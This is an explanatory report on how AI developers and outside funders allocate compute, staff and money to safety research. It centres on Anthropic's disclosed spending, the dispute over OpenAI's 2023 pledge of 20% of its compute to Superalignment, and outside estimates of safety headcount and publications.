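# How AI developers and governments fund AI safety research, and whether the funding keeps pace with deployment

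## How AI developers divide compute between safety, research and customers

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm. Researchers test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, look for signs that it pursues goals its makers never intended, and work out how to supervise software that acts faster than a person can follow. Much of the work on the most capable models, known as frontier models, happens inside the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because outsiders rarely have full access to the models or enough chips to study them. Governments and charities also fund safety research outside these companies.

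Safety research competes with a company's other work for engineers, money and compute. Compute, the computing capacity a developer can use, is usually the scarcest of the three and consists mostly of time on AI chips. Each plan to train or release a model therefore also determines, intentionally or not, how much compute is left for safety.

### One stock of chips

The economics paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides a lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Capability research makes models more capable and includes both experiments and training runs. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces later hazard. The rest goes to inference, which means running a trained model to answer customers' requests. Analysts often count both kinds of research as R&D compute.

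Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave outsiders an unusually close look at its compute when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes this phrase and notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between workloads.

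These uses compete for compute most visibly when demand is high. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic had capped customers' usage during peak hours and, according to a source familiar with the matter, scheduled training around those hours to cut costs. Google sells time on its in-house AI chips, called TPUs, to rival developers Anthropic and Meta. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, relaying a June 2026 Bloomberg report, described Google's own researchers competing for TPUs.

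Some chips that run a developer's models are outside its control, however. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the nonprofit Epoch AI, distinguishes the compute that OpenAI procures and controls from the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI presumably cannot give Microsoft's share to a safety team. It is also unclear how often managers move chips between uses. In 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk carried the view that compute given to research is taken from deployment. A reader objected, without giving a source, that research teams at the top labs work within budgets settled in advance. Anthropic's peak-hour scheduling suggests at least some shifting from hour to hour. Still, if budgets do work that way, safety teams win or lose their compute during planning, well before any surge in customer demand.

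### Why chips run short before money does

Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, told a Group of 20 event in September 2026 that computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", and pointed to shortages of power and labour. TeraWulf, a company building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York, had to compete for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*, which also reported Brown's remark. The shortage also limits what researchers can try. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Next Web that they "need a lot of chips to be able to experiment on new ideas".

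*Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (Epoch AI, 2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It examines a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and about $15.2 billion more for five data centres, before construction began. This evidence comes from one company at a time when lenders were generous, and much of the lending relied on promises from Broadcom and Google to cover part of any losses. Both companies profit when more TPUs go into service.

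Money constrains developers when they order compute. Data centres need sites, permits and grid connections, so developers commit long before they know how much they will need. Anthropic linked its improved revenue per dollar of compute in 2026 to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and some of its chip orders are for delivery between 2028 and 2031. The Indian Express put Anthropic's total commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045, most of which it cannot back out of. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the range of possible needs a "cone of uncertainty". If the company orders too little, customers leave for competitors, but if it orders more than demand supports, it could go bankrupt. Axios quoted Amodei as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against that risk.

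Once a developer has ordered its chips, its total compute is close to fixed. It can rent extra capacity at short notice, usually at a higher price per unit, but otherwise more chips for one use mean fewer for another. Customers bring in revenue, and capability research leads to the next product. Safety projects often do neither, which weakens their case when managers divide up the chips, and a larger cash budget would not by itself get them any chips.

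### What three companies spend

Few developers publish accounts detailed enough to show how they divide their compute. Epoch AI could find figures for only three companies, Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The table gives the amounts in millions of US dollars, with percentages of total expenses calculated from them.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
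|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | included below | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Everything else | 2,900 (30%) | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

The Chinese figures are more reliable because both companies had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. It added a projected loss of $5.2 billion to projected revenue of $4.5 billion to get total expenses, counted the reported $4.1 billion for training models as R&D compute, and inferred inference costs from a reported gross margin of 40%. It could not separate out staff costs. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative, but the revenue projection was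 close to the $4.6 billion that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* gives for 2025.

Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spend more on compute than on everything else combined, and they use more of that compute for research than for serving customers. The summary in Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* puts expenses at two to three times revenue for all three companies, but its table supports that only for Anthropic. The ratio is about six at MiniMax and nearly twelve at Z.ai, where investors were paying for almost all of the research.

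Serving customers takes a shrinking share of Anthropic's compute spending, according to its more recent accounts. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that the customers' share was at most 27%, down from 44% a year earlier, even though revenue had grown fourteenfold. The outlet estimates that training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least $5.93 billion.

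None of these accounts lists safety separately. It falls somewhere within R&D, and R&D compute is itself a broad category. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research. A safety team asking for chips mostly competes with the large, changing set of experiments, where a manager can trim a request without delaying any particular product.

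### What counts as safety research

Even if a company published a figure for its safety compute, readers would still need to know what it covered. It might include monitoring AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little human help. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that Anthropic screens every action its research agents take before it goes through. This protects the company and perhaps others, but it is closer to security than to research. Soni also reported that about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to "safety work", while Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Bloomberg) said it went to "safety monitoring". Readers of the two stories could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the compute went to research or security.

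Security work is also hard to separate from safety work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes that safety should cover unintentional failures and security should cover deliberate attacks, but it notes that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. A team that spends a month trying to trick a model into revealing instructions it should withhold is therefore doing security work by the paper's definition and safety work by the report's. Training the model to refuse such requests is no easier to classify, since developers usually do it in the same late stage of training that makes a model pleasant and useful to customers.

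Dual-use research advances both safety and capability. For example, a method for checking a model's reasoning step by step can expose deception and also raise the model's mathematics scores. Anthropic counted compute that served both purposes equally as capability work, so its published safety share is a conservative estimate. Another developer could count the same compute as safety work and report a higher share.

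What a developer counts as safety can greatly change the share of compute it reports. If it uses 100 units of compute for research and internal operations, with 4 going to projects that everyone would call safety, 4 to dual-use projects and 4 to monitoring, it could honestly report 4%, 8% or 12%. The share also depends on the total used. If research and internal use take two-thirds of all compute, as Tom's Hardware estimates for Anthropic, 12% of that part is 8% of the whole. Compute figures also leave out staff. Anthropic cautioned that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, so a company could hire many more safety researchers with little change in the share of compute it spends on safety.

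### Five ways to tie the money to the models

Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by customers or by the company's own staff. A developer can arrange for safety funding to keep up with deployment in a few ways, which have different effects when plans change.

A fixed share reserves a percentage of compute or spending for safety, so the amount grows with the company and doesn't have to be renegotiated each year. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% covered only the compute the company had secured by then, so it was a fixed amount rather than a fixed share. A fixed share doesn't determine when a model can be released. It also depends on the definitions above, since a developer under pressure can meet its percentage by relabelling other work as safety.

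A developer can use a gate, which bars training or release until specified safety work is done, instead of setting an amount to spend. Many developers have written such conditions into frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Of the available methods, this one ties funding most closely to deployment. Each day a launch is delayed costs money, so managers have a reason to fund the work that would end the delay, but also to make the test easier. A gate also tends to direct money to whatever the next release requires, and does not fund research that might matter three models from now.

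Some safety spending keeps pace with deployment almost by definition. If every agent action needs a check, twice as many actions need roughly twice as much checking, and the developer pays for it without anyone drawing up a safety budget. But this spending only covers oversight of current models with existing methods.

A developer can also publish research goals with dates, such as a promise to have a certain kind of test working by the end of a year. Outsiders can check whether the developer met the goal, which they can't do for most pledged percentages of compute. But the goal is tied to a date, and models may not advance on the same schedule.

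Under the last arrangement, governments and charities fund safety research directly, so a company cannot cut the budget when its launch plans change, but the budget also doesn't rise when the company speeds up. Outside researchers also need access to the models, which they usually depend on developers to provide.

### When funding drifts away from release plans

Safety funding can fall behind without being cut if a developer's training and release plans change and its safety effort does not. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. If a developer growing at that rate set aside a tenth of its compute for safety and then kept the amount fixed, the safety team's share would fall to 2.5% after a year and well under 1% after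 two. The team would have as much compute as before, but far too little to study the newer models.

Short intervals between models make drift harder to notice and correct. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told AP in October 2026 that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks". At six weeks a generation, a half-year study begun at a model's release would come out after four newer models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper opposing a race to build AI as capable as people, argues that if developers replace models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI systems at any given level of capability for safety research. The paper adds that fierce competition draws staff and AI labour towards capabilities work.

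The argument is about incentives and timing, and it does not measure how much safety work racing has displaced. Also, a shorter time at each level does not necessarily mean less progress overall, because many findings carry over from one model to the next, and a stronger model may be a better research assistant than the one it replaced. This objection is stronger for general methods than for tests of a particular model, which have to be run again for each new model.

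Fast releases also make it harder to plan compute for safety work, because developers order chips a year or more ahead. A safety team that finds an alarming behaviour in a new model may want far more compute within days, but the company ordered its current capacity before anyone knew about the problem, possibly several models earlier. Apart from what the company can rent at short notice, the extra chips have to come from those serving customers or from the teams building the next model.

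## OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and committed a fifth of the company's compute to the team's subject, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Developers rarely put a number on their safety efforts. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend). By late May 2024 both men had resigned, OpenAI had broken up the team, and people familiar with its work were telling reporters that it never got anything close to the promised chips. OpenAI maintains that it is keeping the promise. The dispute is largely about how to read a few words of the announcement.

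### The wording of July 2023

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, its word for AI far beyond human ability. The four years end in July 2027, which was also OpenAI's own deadline for solving the core technical problems.

The shorter form comes in the opening paragraph, where OpenAI introduced the new team and promised the 20% "to this effort". On the most natural reading, any OpenAI team could use the 20% for research on superintelligence, but ordinary safety work on ChatGPT would not count towards it. Although "to this effort" sounds like a promise to the team, further down OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. It also described the new work as an addition to its existing work on the safety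 of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation.

The team wanted so many chips because Sutskever and Leike hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. Before relying on such a system, they would have to test their methods, partly by deliberately training models to misbehave and checking whether the tests caught them. These experiments would also take compute, since each involves training a model. "20% of compute is not a small amount", Leike wrote at the time, in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

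### A fixed amount in a growing company

The pledge was a fixed amount, so it did not grow as OpenAI acquired more chips after July 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer holds 100 units of chips when it makes such a pledge, and that its stock doubles every year. The pledge could mean that safety researchers get the use of 20 units throughout the four years. It could also mean that they get a single budget, equal to one year's use of 20 units, to use over the whole term. The developer might release that budget evenly, at 5 units a year, or hold most of it back, releasing 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last.

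| Illustrative example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Whole term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's total compute, in units | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Safety's share with 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| Safety's share with 20 units spread evenly | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Safety's share with most of the 20 units held back | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

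Even under the most generous version, safety's share halves every year, although the researchers keep all their chips. To give safety 20% of its growing stock each year, the developer would have to provide 20, 40, 80 and then 160 units, a total of 300 over the term. The most generous version provides 80, and the other two provide 20 each.

The word "secured" is also ambiguous, since it may include compute OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If the developer in the example had another 200 units on order when it made the pledge, 20% would come to 60 units, and the share would take longer to shrink. OpenAI's announcement didn't say how much compute it had secured, so nobody outside the company could work out what the 20% amounted to.

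### What the team received

Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who described how OpenAI distributed its chips. The team got its compute from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Between quarterly meetings, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models.

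According to these people, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests, even though the team's total compute never came near 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, were involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

One of the sources said OpenAI had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or even 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk of the compute in the fourth. This vagueness would have made it hard for a researcher whose flex request was refused in the winter of 2023 to show that the company had broken its word, because a manager could say the missing compute would come later. Proposals to require a minimum share of safety spending by law would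 also have to specify what the share is a percentage of and when it must be spent.

The source also said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team still published work, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. It had about 25 members left when OpenAI closed it. Even if that was too few to use a fifth of the company's chips, the team's size does not explain why its compute stayed so low, because it kept asking for more than it got.

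Five of Kahn's six sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him within days. Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, never went back to work at OpenAI, and the sources said that without him the team had nobody with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. The sixth source said the problems had been there from the start. The first account implies that the team's compute depended on one executive's standing, while the second implies that even the chief scientist could not get the company to deliver what it had promised. On either account, the public pledge seems to have had little effect on the quarterly budget.

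In the New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman, four employees gave a more specific number, saying the team ended up with 1% to 2% of the company's computing capacity, according to Techzine's summary, *OpenAI CEO under fire*. Kahn's sources were also anonymous and may have included some of these four, so the two reports may not be independent. It is also unclear whether the percentage refers to the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 or to the larger number it had later.

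The team lasted less than a year, so its compute is best compared with the first year of the example. A share of 1% to 2% is far below the 20% of the generous version and below the 5% that an even spread would give. It fits only the version in which the developer holds back most of the compute. That schedule could make sense for a plan that needed its largest runs at the end, once an automated researcher existed. But OpenAI closed the team meant to lead the work during the first of the four years, and none of Kahn's sources described a plan for larger amounts later.

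Kahn's sources had reasons to stay anonymous. Some feared losing their jobs, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back departing employees' shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he had been unaware of the clause and that the company had never enforced it. Anonymity makes it harder to judge what each person could see. People close to one team would know which of its requests had failed, but they might know much less about the compute that went to safety work elsewhere in the company, which OpenAI later made central to its defence.

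### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, the same week that OpenAI announced its new model GPT-4o and made it free to the public. He did not complain in public, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

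Leike resigned the same week and explained why in a series of posts on X. CNN (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" for some time and had reached "a breaking point". He wrote that over the previous months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute, which made its research increasingly hard. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

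Leike's complaint covered far more than his own team's access to chips. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society. Most of these were outside the Superalignment team's remit. By his account, long-term research was losing out to products, and so was safety work much more closely tied to those products.

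William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, gave a similar account of the team's end to a US Senate subcommittee that September. He wrote that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). Unlike Kahn's sources, he made the claim under his own name, but he gave no figures for compute.

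OpenAI confirmed to CNN that it was dissolving the team and moving its members into other research groups. It said the changes had begun in the preceding weeks, which suggests that the decision came before the resignations became public. A spokesperson said the new structure would help the company better achieve its superalignment goals.

### OpenAI's defence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint post that weekend. They said it is hard to make any new technology safe at the first attempt, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. In the full text, which appears in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, they neither mention the 20% nor deny that the team had been short of compute. Instead, they argued that nobody can imagine every future scenario in advance, so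 safety work needs "a very tight feedback loop" with the models the company is building and releasing.

They also promised to keep doing safety research on "different timescales", and said it would be acceptable if the company's safety standards delayed releases. OpenAI did pause some training and shelve a planned release in 2026, which makes the assurance about delays somewhat more credible. The research promise is harder to check, because they named no team, budget or date for the longer-term work in the post.

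Two months later, in a letter dated 22 July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was actually dedicating. The letter described the commitment more loosely than OpenAI had, leaving out both the limit to compute secured by July 2023 and the focus on superintelligence.

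Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Kwon wrote that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. He still limited it to compute OpenAI had already secured, but did not say how much of that compute safety researchers had used. In a post the next day, quoted by NDTV, Altman left out that limit too, describing a commitment of at least 20% of "the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

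Kwon was right that the 2023 announcement did not reserve all the compute for the Superalignment team, since it invited other teams to contribute. But his letter broadened the purpose of the promise. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and listed the safety of current models separately. If all safety work counts, the company can include testing the next ChatGPT model and preventing misuse, which it would have to do anyway. A developer that already used 15% of its compute for such work would need only another 5% for new research to reach 20%.

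On the broader reading, the reports that the team was short of compute and OpenAI's claim that it kept its promise could also both be true. For example, the team could have received 1% of the company's compute while other safety work received 19%. OpenAI may have used 20% for safety, but it did not give the senators the percentage or the list of projects that would have shown this.

### A separate team or safety staff in every team

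In its defence, OpenAI argues partly that safety researchers achieve more when they work alongside the people building products. The Superalignment team was set up separately, with its own leaders, a four-year goal and no product to deliver, which should have protected it from launch dates. Long-term research needs some protection like this, because a manager can almost always postpone a study of future systems without anyone outside the team noticing that quarter.

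That independence also left the Superalignment team with little bargaining power, because OpenAI could launch GPT-4o without giving the team its chips. Embedded safety staff, who work inside product or model-building teams, are in a stronger position when a launch is near. If the company needs their test results before it can release a model, their request for compute becomes part of the launch plan. They also see new models early and can suggest changes during training. Some outside commentators were open to OpenAI's argument at the time, including Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, which The Information published about two weeks after the resignations.

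The drawback for embedded staff is that the launch determines their agenda as well as their budget. A researcher testing a model due out next month has little time for problems that may appear two years from now, and usually reports to a manager whose success depends on releasing the model. The tests may suffer too. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI had pioneered some kinds of testing for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". These tests were tied to releases, which on his account brought pressure to finish quickly as well as resources.

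A formal role in releases also doesn't always give safety staff control over them. OpenAI set up a Deployment Safety Board to review releases. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI (artificial general intelligence) readiness team until 2024, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to NeuronFeed, she recalled that Microsoft, a business partner with access to GPT-4, had released the model in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it.

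The Superalignment team's failure does not show that separate safety teams cannot work, because the team was separate on the organisation chart but not in its access to compute. Its chips came out of the same quarterly budget as everyone else's, and the same executives decided on its requests. A team with its own chips, which nobody could take back without a public decision, would be a much better test of whether separate teams work. The November 2023 board crisis also complicates the case, because if five of Kahn's six sources are right, the team might have kept more of its compute had its leader not voted to dismiss the chief executive.

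OpenAI's model makes long-term work harder to see from outside. While the Superalignment team existed, its members could say how much compute they had and compare it with the pledge. After OpenAI spread them across other groups, no team was responsible for tracking this. Like the broader reading of the 20%, the change makes it harder to tell how much compute goes to problems that no current product has.

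OpenAI has since moved further towards combining safety with other research. It disbanded Campbell's team in 2024, and in July 2026 it merged safety and research under a new vice president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that the company had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to an update in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*. The merger could strengthen safety staff if working more closely with researchers gives them more influence, but outsiders could not tell unless OpenAI published how much compute and how many staff safety work receives.

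## Counting safety staff and papers from outside the companies

AI companies rarely publish how many people or chips they assign to safety, so outsiders have tried to estimate the effort from public information. In 2026 a business intelligence firm counted safety staff from online profiles, a blogger sorted three companies' publications by topic, and a panel of experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). None of them could see budgets or records of chip use, so their measures of people, papers and policies can't be converted into a share of compute such as Anthropic's 6%.

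### Safety staff on LinkedIn

Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, counted safety staff for a Bloomberg columnist after the leading AI companies declined to give her their staff numbers. The columnist, Olson (2026), reported in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the firm had found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The four companies together employed an estimated 11,000 people or more, so safety staff made up at most 3.4%.

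Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, according to the full column in Mint. It counted people who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure or stop them from damaging users' mental health. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, it also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. These participants are often outsiders, so some of the 373 people counted may not have been employees.

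The count also missed people whose profiles are private or whose titles don't indicate safety work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number, and xAI did not reply. She published a separate figure, 119, only for Anthropic, which objected that this "materially understates" its effort because it spreads safety work across all its key teams.

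Anthropic may well be right, but the undercount would have to be very large to change the overall conclusion. If Glass.ai had missed half of the safety staff at the four companies, the true share would still be under 7%, and if it had missed two-thirds, the share would be about 10%. A broader definition of safety staff, such as one that included every engineer who spends part of the week on safeguards, could raise the figure much further.

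A narrower definition of safety staff produces a smaller count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted technical safety staff in full-time equivalents and put Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15. Glass.ai's total leaves 254 people for those two companies and xAI combined, more than five times as many. Hiring between the two counts may explain some of the gap, but xAI probably explains little of it, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

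If Glass.ai repeated its count every year with the same rules, the results could show whether safety hiring keeps up with the rest of a company. OpenAI planned to almost double its headcount in 2026 (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). Evans (2026) gives the Financial Times' figures as 4,500 staff rising to 8,000 by the end of the year, with hiring across every function. A company with 100 safety staff out of 4,500 would need 178 out of 8,000 to keep the same share. If it added no safety staff, the share would fall from 2.2% to about 1.3%.

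Counting staff by job title would distort that comparison. When OpenAI merged safety with research in July 2026, some people may have lost the word "safety" from their titles while doing the same work as before. Companies can also add the word to the title of a job that hasn't changed. The count would also depend on the month it was taken, because some staff are temporary. Anthropic's safety fellowships, for example, last only four months.

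Headcount is also a poor guide to what a team achieves. About a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won Demis Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and one person was the main author of the 84-page document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude should behave. Olson used both examples to argue that companies get a lot of public credit for work done by very few people. The examples also suggest that a small safety team could matter a great deal if it had the chips it needed.

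### Counting papers and blog posts

In 2024, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research, Semafor reported. The count used a broad definition of safety and a database of scholarly articles. OpenAI did not appear among the major contributors, although it already had safety teams.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, instead collected titles from the companies' own websites: 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Gemini, a Google language model, read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so a title with a 55% chance of being about safety counted fully and one with 45%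 did not count. He then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the safety share of its publications had changed.

The trends did not match the companies' reputations. OpenAI's share was rising, Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was clearly falling. Finke wrote that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. He offered an innocent explanation for Anthropic's fall, that the people behind products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, had started to publish more.

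Finke doubted that the share of publications reflects much about the share of effort. In a cross-post of the analysis, he noted that the confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, about six a year, so a single post could move a year's share by roughly 17 percentage points. His method also counted a short blog post the same as a paper that took a large team a year. The companies' lists also differ, because Google DeepMind indexes its papers while OpenAI puts only selected work on its blog.

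One reader of the cross-post pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Finke agreed to add it to a second version. Another reader argued that Google DeepMind's many papers in other sciences lower its safety share, though they are unrelated to its language models. The same reader thought public data could not answer the question, because companies seldom publish research that improves their best models. If so, safety probably makes up a larger share of a company's published language-model research than of all its language-model research.

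The Future of Life Institute avoids some of these problems by counting safety papers without calculating a share. It includes research relevant to extreme risks, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities, but leaves out papers on hallucinations.

| Safety publications | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
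| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's safety papers nearly doubled in 2025, while Finke found a falling share for the company. Both can be true if its other publications grew even faster, but the missing alignment blog may also explain the difference. At Google DeepMind the number of safety papers fell between 2023 and 2025, although Finke found a slightly rising share. OpenAI's number rose sharply in 2024 and then dropped, so whether it supports his upward trend depends on the starting year. The institute's series may also be slightly inconsistent, because Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracking project AI Lab Watch, compiled it up to July 2025, and the institute's staff, who continued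 it, may have judged differently what to include.

A lasting fall in either count could mean that a company had cut safety research, but it could equally reflect a change in publication policy. The number would drop if lawyers reviewed papers more slowly or managers withheld findings they thought would help attackers, even if no researcher changed jobs. Finke wrote that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. His account is second-hand, and only the lack of resources is a funding problem. Papers also appear months after the work, so a cut in staff or chips might not show up until much later.

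Some safety work never becomes a paper. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that more than ten technical staff work in its safety centre, which builds classifiers and prevents jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), but the company has no entries in the publication table.

### What the AI Safety Index grades rest on

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence the institute gathered up to 3 June 2026. Most of that evidence was public, including company policies, research papers, test results and news reports. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

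The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little.

This makes changes in the grades hard to interpret. xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it ignored the survey. Its practices may have got worse, but the reviewers also had less information. A small difference in score can also change a grade. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was two hundredths of a point below the cutoff for a C+, its grade in the previous edition, and the institute printed a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

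The reviewers' own views may also affect the grades. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long called for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. A sceptical panel might have graded the same evidence differently, although the list of who answered the survey would be the same.

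The index is weaker evidence on resources than its length suggests, because none of its 37 indicators measures a company's safety budget, staff or compute. One survey question did ask companies for the approximate number of technical staff on each safety research team, counting each person once and separating work on current products from longer-term research. Answers from every company would have settled much of the argument over Glass.ai's figures, but only Z.ai gave a number. OpenAI listed its teams without their sizes, shortly before its July reorganisation.

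A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". The advice is not among the institute's main recommendations to OpenAI in 2026, but without staff numbers nobody outside the company can tell whether it was followed.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to an international fund for independent alignment research, and that Google DeepMind's fund for outside safety research distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year. OpenAI's contribution equals about 0.15% of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimated the company spent on R&D compute in 2024. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has committed $25 billion, at least $1 billion of it due within a year of March 2026, but this covers curing diseases as well as making society more resilient to AI.

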